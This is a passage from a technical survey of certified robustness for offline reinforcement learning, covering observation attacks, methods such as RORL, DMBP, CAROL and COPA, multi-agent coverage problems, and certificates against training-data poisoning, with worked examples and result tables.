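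If a method guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that its estimated probabilities were within 5 percentage points of the true ones at every return level, certifying the median against B = σ would use the estimated 11th percentile instead of the 16th. The median could not be certified for any budget above 1.64σ. With 10,000 fresh episodes, the same kind of guarantee has an error of 1.36 points, which allows a budget of up to 2.2σ.

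Some recent results come closer to such a guarantee. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a concentration theorem for the estimate after one step of the recursion, which applies at each point of the distribution, and uses it to argue for different amounts of pessimism at different quantiles. Pessimism moves the estimate in the safe direction, but a certificate must also establish how far the estimate has to move, and with what confidence, after the errors of all the steps have combined.

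*Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) estimates the joint distribution of several returns, using a kernel-based distance between distributions. Estimating reward and safety cost jointly in this way could help certify the teams that Zhu and colleagues attacked, whose costs rose while their rewards stayed intact. However, a small kernel distance does not by itself limit the error at a given percentile, so this method too would need an additional argument.

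### What the data must contain

All these estimates rely on coverage. Dai and colleagues assume that the corrector's largest value, the usual measure of coverage, is finite. This assumption fails if a deterministic controller collected the data and the smoothing noise makes the evaluated policy take a different action.

One can replace the assumption with a pessimistic rule. If rewards are never negative, the rule treats an episode as over, with no further reward, as soon as the smoothed policy picks an action that the data do not contain in that state. The resulting return is a valid lower bound, and the data cover everything that counts towards it. However, the bound can be far below the true return. If the noise triggers an unrecorded action in 0.5% of steps, only 37% of 200-step episodes finish, so a policy that would otherwise score perfectly gets a clean mean of at most about 0.37 if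 scoring requires a full episode. With continuous observations, exact states almost never recur, so one must also decide how close a recorded state has to be to count as a match.

Missing data matters more under attack. If the smoothed policy leaves the recorded region in 1% of clean episodes, an attacker with B = σ could raise this to as much as 9%. The theorem accounts for the increase as long as the clean estimate assigns those episodes the lowest possible return. If a network instead estimates their returns too optimistically, the certificate can be wrong without any sign of it in the data.

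Doubling σ therefore halves B/σ but also takes the policy outside the recorded data more often. The best remedy is to collect suitable data. Jiang and Xie report that operators of one-step decision systems, such as recommenders, often add a little random exploration so that the logs remain useful for evaluating other policies. Adding the smoothing noise to the controller that collects the data would serve the same purpose. If that controller is already the smoothed policy, its logged episodes can replace the fresh ones, and the percentile certificate needs no off-policy evaluation.

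For teams, coverage becomes harder with every additional agent because the reward depends on the joint action. Suppose each of four agents picks its preferred action in 90% of steps, and the data come from agents that chose between two actions at random. The corrector for the preferred joint action is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5, even if the environment has only one state. For sixteen agents it is about 12,000. The finite-data margin κ of Dai and colleagues grows in proportion to the corrector, so a dataset large enough for one robot may yield no certificate for a team of sixteen.

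## Training for robustness without interaction

Off-policy evaluation assesses a finished policy. If the guaranteed return is too low, someone has to train a more robust policy, using the same recorded data if no environment is available. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Robust Policy* that ordinary offline training can weaken a policy's robustness to observation perturbations. Most robust training methods assume a simulator, but some of their parts don't use it.

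### Which parts of certified training need an environment

A bound-propagation loss needs only recorded states. It penalises any overlap between the possible Q-values of the best action and those of the others. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes two versions for PPO agents. SA-PPO limits how far the action can move under perturbation, and RADIAL-PPO optimises a bound on the training loss. Both were developed with simulators, but the bounds require only the weights and a state.

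In offline training, a loss that widens margins does so only near recorded states. Suppose the recorded states form a grid with a spacing of 0.5 in each coordinate, and ε is 0.05. The ε-balls around them cover 20% of the range of one coordinate, but only about one part in 10¹² of a space with 17 coordinates, the observation size of the simulated walking robot Walker2d. Real trajectories occupy far less of the space than a grid does, so coverage of the states the agent normally visits is better than this, but an attack may drive the agent away from those trajectories.

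At run time, the agent can check whether its action is the same everywhere within ε of the altered observation. If it is, the attack did not change the action at that step, because the true observation also lies within that distance. But the training loss may have stabilised an action whose value the network overestimated.

Training on attacked episodes requires interaction. When an attacker alters an observation and the agent takes a different action, the environment must produce the next state for the learner to train on. A fixed dataset contains only the states that followed the recorded actions.

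The third common ingredient, a worst-case value target, can overestimate a state's value under attack when the agent learns only from recorded transitions. It replaces the maximum in r + γ max Q(s′, a′) with the lowest Q-value among the actions that an attacker could induce in s′. Suppose the recorded action in s′ is worth 10, and the attacker can also induce an action that is missing from the data, which has a true value of 0 but which the network values at 30. The ordinary target uses 30 and the worst-case target uses 10, but the state is worth 0 under attack. An agent that could interact with the environment would eventually take the bad action under attack and learn its value.

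Conservative offline methods help by lowering the values of unrecorded actions. If the penalty lowers the estimate from 30 to −5, the worst-case target becomes −5 and is a valid lower bound. But nobody knows how large the penalty has to be. A very large penalty gives a very low value to every state where an attacker could induce an unrecorded action, even a harmless one, and the targets carry these low values back to earlier states.

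The stability loss reduces this problem. If the bounds show that no perturbation can change the action in s′, the set of inducible actions contains only the policy's own choice. When that choice is the recorded action, the target of 10 is correct and does not depend on the value of the unrecorded action.

### RORL: smoothing around recorded states

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) built *RORL*, an offline method with similar losses that searches for harmful perturbations instead of computing bounds. They first attacked a policy trained with CQL, an offline method that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. For each recorded state of Walker2d, they searched within an ℓ∞ limit for the observation that changed the action distribution most. The Q-values shifted further as the limit grew from 0.05 to 0.14, and even tiny perturbations clearly lowered the return.

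One remedy is to train the Q-function to give similar values to neighbouring states, but offline this can spread high values into dangerous areas. Suppose a recorded state at the edge of a cliff has value 10, and a point 0.05 further on is over the edge and has value 0. Smoothing pulls the estimate for the second point towards 10. The network's input may be the robot's true state or a false one reported by an attacker. If the robot really is at the second point, the value is 0, but if an attacker reports that point while the robot is at the first, the agent should act as it would at the first.

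RORL handles this with ten Q-networks and three loss terms for each. The first is the usual training target, computed from the lowest of the ten estimates for the next state. The second smooths the Q-values. For a recorded state s and action a, the algorithm searches for the perturbed state ŝ that maximises

(1 − τ)·max(d, 0)² + τ·min(d, 0)², where d = Q(ŝ, a) − Q(s, a),

and then trains the network to reduce this quantity. With τ = 0.2, for example, an estimate that is too high by 1 costs 0.8 and one that is too low by 1 costs 0.2. The asymmetry reflects the view that underestimates near the data do little harm, while overestimates can attract the policy.

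The third term lowers the values of perturbed states paired with the actions the policy would take there. The reduction depends on how much the ten networks disagree, which RORL measures by the standard deviation u of their estimates. If three networks estimated 8, 10 and 12, u would be 1.63 and each network's target would be 1.63 below its current estimate. Because the target moves down with the estimate, the term keeps lowering the estimates as long as the networks disagree, and only the other two terms stop the decrease.

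The policy has its own smoothing term, which penalises the largest change in its action distribution that the search finds within the limit. RORL also trains the policy to maximise the lowest of the ten Q-values, which favours actions to which all ten networks assign high values.

All of this training uses only recorded transitions. But a search can miss the worst perturbation, so a small smoothing loss does not prove that the network is smooth. Replacing the search with bound propagation would guarantee a limit on how much the network's output can change around each recorded state. This would need no additional data, though the bounds might be loose.

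### What RORL's theory covers

Yang, Bai and colleagues analyse a simplified version in linear problems, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features φ(s, a). Offline algorithms for such problems subtract an uncertainty penalty from each estimated value,

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where the matrix Λ adds up φφᵀ over the data. In directions with many examples the penalty is small, and in a direction with none it is infinite.

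Smoothing adds a matrix to Λ, built from the differences between the features of perturbed and recorded states. If these differences span the feature space for at least one recorded state, the sum is invertible and the penalty is finite everywhere. For example, suppose the features are the two coordinates of the state, and the data contain the state (1, 0) 100 times. Then Λ has 100 on its diagonal for the first direction and 0 for the second. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 adds about mε²/3 = 0.33 to both entries, where m = 100 is the number of records. The penalty in the second direction falls from infinity to 1.73β, compared with 0.10β in the first.

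Since a larger Λ means a smaller penalty, RORL has a tighter bound than PBRL, an earlier method that also penalises disagreement but has no smoothing term. However, smoothing adds an assumption about neighbouring states without adding information about them. In the example, it amounts to ridge regression, which introduces bias by shrinking the fitted weights towards zero. The constant β has to cover that bias, so the larger Λ alone implies a tighter bound only if β is the same for both methods.

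The bound also covers only the case where nobody perturbs the observations, limiting how far the learned policy's return falls short of the best possible return. Even in linear problems, it gives no lower limit on the return under attack, so it is not a robustness certificate.

### RORL under attack

Yang, Bai and colleagues tested RORL on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, where a score of 0 means a random policy and 100 an expert. Without attacks, RORL averaged 85.7 over 15 datasets from three simulated walking and running robots, while CQL averaged 70.2 and PBRL 74.4. EDAC, which needs 10 to 50 Q-networks on these tasks, averaged 82.9 in its own paper and 71.2 in the RORL paper's rerun with ten networks.

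For the attack experiments, they trained RORL with larger perturbations, between 0.01 and 0.07 instead of between 0.001 and 0.01. The high clean scores and the robustness results therefore come from differently trained networks. The attacker altered normalised observations by up to 0.3 per coordinate, more than four times the largest limit used in training, and tried three approaches:

- random perturbations,
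- the perturbation that changes the action distribution most,
- the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.

The second and third types of attack each came in two versions, a simple search that picks the best of 50 random candidates and a stronger one that takes ten gradient steps from each of 20 starting points. RORL held up better than EDAC and a plain ten-network baseline under all five attacks. Random perturbations barely affected any of the ensemble methods, and the gradient search did more damage than the simple one.

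Removing RORL's terms one at a time on the Walker2d data showed that the penalty for disagreement between networks mattered most. Smoothing the policy mattered mainly for perturbations above 0.2, and smoothing the Q-values mattered least. This last result fits poorly with the theory, in which smoothing the Q-values gives RORL its tighter bound.

Later tests by Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, show how much the results depend on the task. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the observations of a RORL policy trained on expert data for HalfCheetah, a running robot, and its score fell from 108.5 to 15.4. On Walker2d data of mixed quality, the score was 88.7 without noise and 89.4 with noise of 0.15. They applied the noise to raw observations, whereas RORL's own tests used normalised ones, so the noise levels in the two papers are not directly comparable. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic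 for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) complains more generally that related offline studies use different settings and assumptions.

RORL's evidence is therefore empirical robustness. It provides no certificate for the neural networks that would be deployed.

### Denoising the observation before acting

Instead of training the policy to tolerate a wrong observation, Yang and Xu try to reconstruct the right one. DMBP uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. During training, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to a recorded state,

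s̃ = √ᾱ · s + √(1 − ᾱ) · η,

where η is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ sets the noise level. The network predicts η, and subtracting the prediction recovers an estimate of s. At ᾱ = 0.99, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so an error of 0.2 in the predicted η shifts the estimated state by about 0.02.

The network also receives the agent's last action and its own four most recent state estimates, which help it estimate the robot's current state. At run time, DMBP denoises 50 copies of the observation it receives in parallel and passes their average to the policy. DMBP works with any policy that takes states as input, and the denoiser trains entirely on recorded trajectories.

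Errors can build up when the model is fed its own estimates. Yang and Xu address this by unrolling the model over several consecutive steps in training, so that later predictions depend on its earlier reconstructions instead of the true states. On expert data for Hopper, a one-legged robot, a model trained on single steps got worse as training continued. Performance under noise levelled off once the unrolled sequence reached six steps.

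The paper's only bound applies to this training loss. Training aims to make the true states likely under the model's output, measured by average log-probability. This is difficult to compute directly, so Yang and Xu start from an upper bound on the negative log-probability, as is standard for diffusion models. They then drop the bound's constants and weights, so the loss they minimise is no longer that bound. The derivation also assumes that the agent knows the first state exactly and that observations have Gaussian noise.

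An attacker can choose a perturbation that Gaussian noise would almost never produce, and a small average loss is weak evidence that the error on that perturbation is small. The bound does not limit how far the action can move or how low the return can fall.

The table gives D4RL scores under an attack designed to change the policy's action as much as possible. "Mixed" means D4RL's medium-replay data, which were collected while a policy trained to a medium level of skill.

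| Data | Limit | CQL, no attack | CQL, attacked | CQL with DMBP, attacked | RORL, no attack | RORL, attacked | RORL with DMBP, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 93.0 | 12.4 | 61.2 | 108.5 | 14.1 | 54.3 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.10 | 47.0 | 29.0 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 22.5 | 62.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 109.1 | 22.6 | 73.9 | 110.4 | 36.6 | 59.0 |
| Hopper, mixed | 0.10 | 96.9 | 32.1 | 88.9 | 103.1 | 51.6 | 97.5 |
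| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 108.8 | 64.1 | 97.6 | 104.8 | 61.9 | 83.8 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 0.15 | 79.9 | 19.7 | 78.4 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 90.5 |

DMBP recovered nearly all the lost reward on mixed data but much less on expert data, possibly because expert recordings cover a narrow set of movements and so show the denoiser few of the states that follow a mistake. On the expert Hopper data, DMBP lowered RORL's score from 79.8 to 59.4 under an attack that minimises the estimated value.

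The attacks were also fairly weak. At each step, Yang and Xu drew 20 random perturbations, denoised each one when DMBP was in use, and kept the most harmful result. In RORL's experiments, a gradient search had already done more damage than choosing among 50 random candidates. A stronger attacker would follow gradients through the denoiser. It could also push the remembered estimates in one direction over several steps until the denoiser outputs a false position.

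*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) found that DMBP performed poorly when simply added to the paper's own system, because DMBP relies on the true initial state. Users must also choose the number of denoising steps by hand for each size and type of noise, which is hard when the attacker is unknown. That study tried a range of step counts at test time and reported the best results. *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP assumes clean training data, so it offers no protection if the dataset has been corrupted.

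A policy that uses a denoiser like DMBP could still be certified with the percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues if the agent added its own Gaussian noise to every observation, including the first, before denoising. Estimating the clean returns of the whole system offline is harder than for an ordinary policy, because the action depends on the denoiser's recent estimates as well as the current state. An evaluation method that uses the distribution corrector would have to treat these estimates as part of the state.

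### Do smoothed agents need an environment?

Sun, Gao and Weng trained their 2024 smoothed agents with interaction, but the two kinds of agent depend on it to different degrees. S-DQN, the Q-learning version, collects transitions by acting on observations that have been noised and then denoised. It then updates the denoiser D and leaves the pretrained Q-network unchanged. The denoiser's reconstruction loss requires only states, and its second loss compares Q(D(s + noise), a) with r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Both losses could be computed from recorded transitions.

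The maximum in the second loss may again select an overestimated action. This does less harm than in ordinary Q-learning, because the Q-network never trains on these targets, so its errors cannot feed back into later targets. A loss that matches the denoised Q-values to those of the clean state would avoid the maximum. Neither variant is part of the published method.

S-PPO, the version for continuous actions, is harder to train offline. PPO improves a policy using episodes the current policy has just produced, and S-PPO collects these with the smoothed policy. A fixed dataset can't supply new episodes after each update.

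S-PPO contributes a form of smoothing that suits many offline tasks, since robot policies usually output continuous values. For each action coordinate, the agent takes the median output over noisy copies of the observation. A few extreme values barely affect this median, and the shift argument behind randomized smoothing bounds it. Under a perturbation of length r, the median stays between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the outputs on noisy copies of the clean observation. For r = σ/2, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the sampled outputs at these percentiles are 0.40 and 0.46, the attacked median stays in that range, apart from sampling error. An offline policy can use this smoothing without new data.

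This limits one action at a time. Turning it into a guarantee on the return requires knowing how the environment responds to a slightly different action.

### Certifying through a learned model

CAROL (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri) trains a network to model the environment by predicting the next state and reward, then propagates intervals through the policy and the model in turn. It uses the lowest total reward in the resulting interval both as a training signal and as a certificate. Unlike policy smoothing, it requires no added noise at run time.

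Their paper illustrates the calculation with a one-dimensional example. The state starts at 1, and the policy's action equals the observed state. The reward and the next state both equal s + a, with zero-mean noise added to the next state. Without an attack, the expected reward over two steps is 6. If an attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state lie between 1.5 and 2.5, ignoring the noise. The second observation and action then lie between 1 and 3, so the second reward lies between 2.5 and 5.5. The expected total is therefore at least 4.

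This assumes a perfect model. CAROL widens each prediction by the model's error. If each predicted state and reward could be off by up to 0.1, the guaranteed total would fall from 4 to 3.6. The first reward could be as low as 1.4 and the second as low as 2.2, because the second prediction includes the earlier error as well as its own.

The guarantee has a statistical part as well. Let T be the number of steps, N the number of sampled rollouts, and δ_E the probability that the model's error exceeds the allowance at a step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true return under the worst attack is at least

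R̂ − √(V/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T)·C,

where R̂ is the average of the computed lower bounds and V is their variance. C depends on the model's largest possible error and on how fast errors grow through the model, policy and reward function.

The last term can be large. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri set δ_E to 10%, so over ten steps the chance of at least one excessive error is 65%. Suppose the maximum error is 0.1, the policy and reward function pass errors on without amplifying them, and the model doubles them at each step. Then C is about 203, and the last term subtracts about 132. The paper's certified figures come from R̂ without either correction. Each figure averages 25 starting states, so for 95% confidence the middle term would subtract 0.89 standard deviations.

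Even so, the certificates cover only short stretches. CAROL's certified reward was already poor at 10 steps for Ant, the four-legged robot, and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, whose full episodes last 1,000 steps. The certificates also cover only perturbations of 1/255, or about 0.004, although CAROL trained its policies against perturbations of 0.05 to 0.075. CAROL did better in empirical tests. Under an attack at the training limit, its Ant policy earned a reward of 5,362, compared with 406 for the same model-based algorithm without the robustness loss. On Walker2d, however, SA-PPO earned 4,444 and CAROL 3,774.

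CAROL learns online, alternating between fitting the model, improving the policy and collecting new data with that policy, so the model keeps learning about the states the agent now visits. In an experiment close to the offline case, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri compared policies fairly by training five further models on 800,000 steps of data from random policies. Certified rewards in these models were comparable to those in the jointly trained model, though slightly worse.

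That experiment shows that a model fitted to fixed data can yield a certificate for a policy that did not collect the data. But held-out transitions from the same dataset measure the model's error only in the situations that the dataset covers. An attacker could steer the agent towards the 10% of cases in which the error exceeds the allowance, or to states that the data do not contain.

An offline version could not collect new data, and its error allowance would have to vary with the state and action. The allowance could be small near many recorded transitions, but far from them it would have to include every next state that physics or a known speed limit permits. The bound on the return would then be very low unless the policy stayed near the data. Disagreement among several models could indicate where to increase the allowance, but models trained on the same data can agree and still be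 wrong.

The confidence level would also need to be much stricter. Keeping every error within the allowance for ten steps with 95% probability requires δ_E of about 0.5%. For the same probability over a full 1,000-step episode, the model could exceed its allowance only about once in 20,000 predictions. These figures don't account for the differences between attacked and held-out states.

### Teams and unseen joint actions

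RORL, DMBP and CAROL are single-agent methods. With multiple agents, the data may contain every action of every agent but still lack the combinations of actions that an attacker can cause.

Suppose two robots approach each other in a corridor, and each can keep to its own left or right. The recorded teams always agreed, so the data contain only (left, left) and (right, right), each worth 10. If the robots choose differently, they collide and get 0. Each robot took both actions in the data, so a conservative method that checks one agent at a time finds no unrecorded action to penalise.

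Value decomposition then fills in the missing combinations incorrectly. VDN must fit Q₁(left) + Q₂(left) = 10 and Q₁(right) + Q₂(right) = 10. However it divides these values between the robots, its estimates for the two collisions add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. QMIX has the same problem. If robot 1's network rates left at least as high as right, then replacing robot 1's right with left in (right, right) cannot lower the joint value, so QMIX estimates (left, right) at 10 or more. If the network rates right higher, the same argument starting from (left, left) shows that QMIX estimates (right, left) at 10 or more.

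A worst-case target has the same error. If an attacker can make robot 2 choose right while robot 1 keeps left, and the network values that collision at 10, the target stays at 10 although the true worst case is 0. RORL's uncertainty penalty might not correct this. If all ten networks give each robot a share of 5 for either action, they all value the collision at 10 and the penalty is zero.

A separate critic for the joint action could represent the collision correctly, but the data don't train it to do so. Penalising every unrecorded joint action would be safe, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and the data record only one of these for a state that occurs once.

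Action certificates avoid the problem wherever they hold. A bound-propagation loss can train each agent's network on that agent's recorded observations, without using the joint value. If no perturbation within the limit can change any agent's action, the attacker cannot produce an unseen joint action at that step. If some actions can change, only the joint actions that the attacker could still induce matter, as in the tree search of Mu and colleagues.

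For the remaining cases, a return certificate needs either data on the alternative joint actions or the pessimistic rule for missing data. That rule would make the guarantee worthless if it applied at the first step of an episode. Whoever collects the data can cover some of the alternatives by occasionally making one agent deviate while the others act normally. With four agents and five actions, this requires 16 deviations from the usual joint action in each state, compared with 624 to cover every alternative. These 16 are enough to learn the immediate effects of an attack on one agent. An attacker who can change two agents' actions at once adds 96 combinations.

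## Certificates against corrupted training data

The offline methods described so far assume that their training data is correct. RORL and DMBP are designed for an attacker who alters observations after training, and CoinDICE treats the recorded rewards as true. But offline datasets often come from someone else, and an attacker may have falsified part of the data. The main certified defences for offline reinforcement learning protect against this kind of attack, called poisoning, and assume that the trained policy receives true observations. "Certified robust offline reinforcement learning" therefore often means protection from poisoning, although Yao and Du use similar terms for protection from observation perturbations.

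A poisoning certificate covers a limited number of corrupted training records, because the attacker may rewrite a record completely and so change the policy that training produces. An observation certificate instead covers changes of limited size, because the attacker can alter the trained policy's input at every step.

### One vote for each part of the data

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first computable certificates against general poisoning of offline data. It assigns each recorded trajectory to one of u separate parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the trajectory's contents into a number. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains a subpolicy on each part, and the subpolicies vote on the action at each step.

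Adding or deleting a trajectory changes only one part of the training data, because the hash depends only on the trajectory. K such changes therefore affect at most K subpolicies. The others stay the same if training is deterministic, which requires a fixed random seed. One false trajectory in COPA affects one voter, whereas one false message in AME affects many because the message subsets overlap.

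In the worst case, each affected subpolicy moves its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the leader has n₁ votes, the runner-up has n₂ and the leader wins ties, the action stays the same for up to

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

changes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 34 of 50 subpolicies vote to go forward, 12 to stay and 4 to go back. Then K is 11, since 11 switched votes give a tie at 23 and the twelfth gives "stay" a lead of 24 to 22. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old one may sit in one part and the new one in another, so K = 11 covers five replacements.

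This certificate requires no sampling and has no failure probability. However, 50 subpolicies can never tolerate more than 25 changes, even when they all agree. Splitting the data into more parts raises this limit but leaves less data for each subpolicy.

The count also works when the data may already be corrupted, because undoing the attacker's changes takes as many changes as making them. If the votes give K = 11 and the attacker made at most 11 changes, the clean data would have led to the same action.

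### Voting over several steps

Because the vote may be close at a critical moment, COPA's second scheme adds up the votes from the last few steps, assuming that good actions rarely change from one step to the next. In an example by Wu and colleagues, six subpolicies currently split three to three between two actions, so a single corrupted trajectory can change the outcome. But over the last seven steps, the first action received 36 of 42 votes, a lead of 30. A corrupted subpolicy can switch all seven of its votes and reduce the lead by up to 14, so the action survives two corrupted subpolicies but might not survive three.

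At each step, the third scheme chooses the window with the largest average lead per step. In the same example, with windows of up to eight steps, it tolerates only one corrupted subpolicy. An attacker who controls two can give the latest step the largest lead, so that the policy considers that step alone.

Wu and colleagues tested the schemes on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on Highway, a driving simulator. The table shows results for 50 subpolicies trained with the Q-learning method DQN. The first number is the average reward, and the second is the average number of changes an action tolerates.

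| Environment | Ordinary policy | One-step vote | Four-step vote | Adaptive window, up to 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 / 16.8 | 11.65 / 17.2 | 11.90 / 16.9 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 / 2.1 | 14.95 / 1.9 | 45.00 / 1.6 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 / 7.2 | 13.43 / 6.3 | 22.51 / 6.3 |

Windows help slightly in Freeway, where the agent mostly keeps moving forward. In the other two environments, good actions change often, so old votes are misleading. In Highway, the one-step policy changed its action in 55.5% of steps. In Breakout, the policy tolerates only about two changes to a dataset of 209,049 recorded trajectories.

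### From actions to the return

In a deterministic environment, if every action in the episode tolerates K changes to the training data, those changes cannot alter the return. When some actions tolerate fewer, COPA uses CROP's tree search but raises K instead of the perturbation limit.

The search needs the set of actions that an attacker can produce by switching K votes. Suppose three actions have 20, 18 and 12 votes, and the third wins ties. Switching four votes could bring the first and third actions level at 16, but the second would still lead with 18. With five, the attacker can take three votes from the first action and two from the second, and the third then wins a tie with the first at 17. COPA's rule for one-step votes checks all rival actions together in this way, so it avoids the gap that a third action can create in the team search of Mu and colleagues.

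To limit the size of the tree, Wu and colleagues searched only 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout. Without poisoning, the one-step DQN policy scored 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout over those steps. In Highway they searched the full 30 steps, and the score was 28.31. COPA learns offline, but the search requires playing the game, so certifying the return needs a simulator.

### Adding noise to the training

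COPA's vote needs discrete actions, and its search needs a deterministic environment. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove both restrictions with differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. Their training method limits how far each record can move the network's weights in an update, then adds Gaussian noise. A record is either a trajectory or a single transition, depending on the version.

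Let M be this random training procedure, and let D and D̃ be two datasets that differ in at most r records. Differential privacy guarantees, for every set S of possible policies,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^λ · Pr[M(D̃) ∈ S] + δ,

where λ and δ grow with r and shrink with more noise. The inequality also covers anything computed from the policy, including its return. If returns lie between 0 and b and the policies trained on clean data have an average return of J, applying the inequality at every reward level gives an average of at least e^(−λ)(J − bδ) after poisoning. With J = 0.9b, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.54b.

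Liu and colleagues get their best results with Rényi differential privacy, a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss over many updates. On Freeway, at the same noise level, it raised the average number of corrupted trajectories that a DQN action tolerates from 0.7 to 58.7. The next table compares this version with their own run of COPA, using 50 subpolicies or 50 noisy policies.

| Game | Defence | Reward without poisoning | Trajectories tolerated, average | Trajectories tolerated, maximum |
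|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway | Differential privacy | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout | Differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |

The gain is large on Freeway, but on Breakout the average rises by only 15%. Ordinary training gave rewards of 20.1 on Freeway and 385.4 on Breakout, so both defences reduce reward somewhat.

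Liu and colleagues' most striking comparison is misleading. They report that on Freeway their method keeps at least half the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories corrupted, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Their dataset has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one, so the COPA figure must refer to the original dataset of 121,892. The percentages then correspond to about 70 and 10 trajectories, a sevenfold difference instead of a nine-hundredfold one.

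The certificates could be compared with attacks on HalfCheetah, which has continuous actions. Noisy training on 2,000 trajectories gave a return of 87.0. With 200 corrupted trajectories, the certified return was 48.76, and an attack that reversed the sign of the rewards in that many trajectories lowered the return to 68.49. With 400, the certified return was 23.17 and the return under attack was 60.97. The attacks changed only rewards, so a stronger one might come closer to the certificate.

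The guarantee applies to the average over all policies that the random training could produce, so the one policy an operator deploys may do worse. The confidence margin also looks too small. Liu and colleagues estimate the clean return from 500 episodes, ten for each of 50 policies, and subtract 8.7% of the return range using a formula for independent samples. Episodes of the same policy are not independent, and with only 50 independent values the formula would subtract 27.6%.

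A limited search found no certified successor, which is weak evidence that none exists. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites both certificates, argues that rigid local limits made earlier attacks weaker than necessary, and reports that current offline algorithms are fragile. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proposes a defence that weights trajectories using a classifier and a small vetted reference set, so it needs some trusted data, which neither certificate requires.

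### Why neither guarantee implies the other

Suppose all 50 of COPA's subpolicies learned to brake when a distance reading falls below 10 metres, and the true reading is 9.9. The vote is unanimous, so the action tolerates the maximum of 25 changes to the training data. However, an attacker who raises the reading by 0.2 metres changes all 50 votes. Subpolicies trained on separate data can still fail together because they receive the same observation and may have learned nearly the same rule from similar data. Differential privacy has the same limitation because it compares policies trained on different datasets but run on true observations.

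Conversely, a poisoned policy can have very large certified radii. If the false data teach the car never to brake, whatever the reading, smoothing certifies only that the car will still not brake when the reading is perturbed.

If the operator measured this car's clean return in the real environment, the percentile bound of Kumar and colleagues would reveal its poor performance, because the bound would start from that poor return. But an offline operator estimates the return from recorded data, which the attacker may also have altered. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the distribution corrector gives a weight of 10 to 1% of the records. If the attacker changes the rewards in those records from 0 to 1, the estimated value rises by 0.1, so even a correct observation certificate can start from a false clean return.

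### Training on corrupted data, then perturbing observations

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested policies against both threats. They build on Decision Transformer, which learns to predict the recorded action from past states, past actions and the reward still to come. It never estimates Q-values, so false rewards cannot spread through its training targets from one state to another.

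Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) adds three measures to the Decision Transformer. It randomly blanks parts of the network's internal representation of the inputs. It gives less weight to recorded actions and rewards that the network predicts badly, since these are more likely to be corrupted. When a prediction error is far outside the usual range, it replaces the recorded value with the network's prediction.

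The main tests used data with 30% of the states, actions or rewards corrupted, and often kept only 1% or 10% of the original trajectories. With random corruption, RDT's average score over all tasks was 57.8, compared with 45.1 for the plain Decision Transformer and 29.3 for RIQL, a Q-learning method designed for corrupted data. With adversarial corruption, the scores were 54.3, 41.7 and 30.1, respectively.

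Xu and colleagues then trained the methods on data with random corruption in all three elements and perturbed the observations of the finished policies. RORL, which handles perturbed observations well after clean training, failed on these tasks because of the corrupted data. The performance of Decision Transformer and RIQL dropped significantly as the perturbations grew, so some tolerance of corrupted data does not by itself protect a policy from perturbed observations. RDT remained stable up to the largest perturbation scale, 0.5.

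RDT's stability was shown only empirically. The perturbations were random or the most harmful of several random samples, so a gradient search might find more harmful ones. The corruption also far exceeded what either certificate can cover. When 30% of transitions are corrupted, almost every long trajectory contains some, so every part of COPA's data is corrupted.

### What a combined certificate would have to bound

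A combined action certificate can extend COPA's count. For each subpolicy, bound propagation can check whether its action stays the same for every observation within the limit. Let c be the number of subpolicies that pass this check and vote for the leading action. The attacker may change all other votes through the observation and K of the c votes through the data, so the action is safe for

K = ⌊(2c − u)/2⌋

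if the leader wins ties. In the earlier example, suppose 30 of the 34 forward votes pass. Then K falls from 11 to 5. With a four-step vote, the check has to hold for all four observations, since each altered observation affects four decisions.

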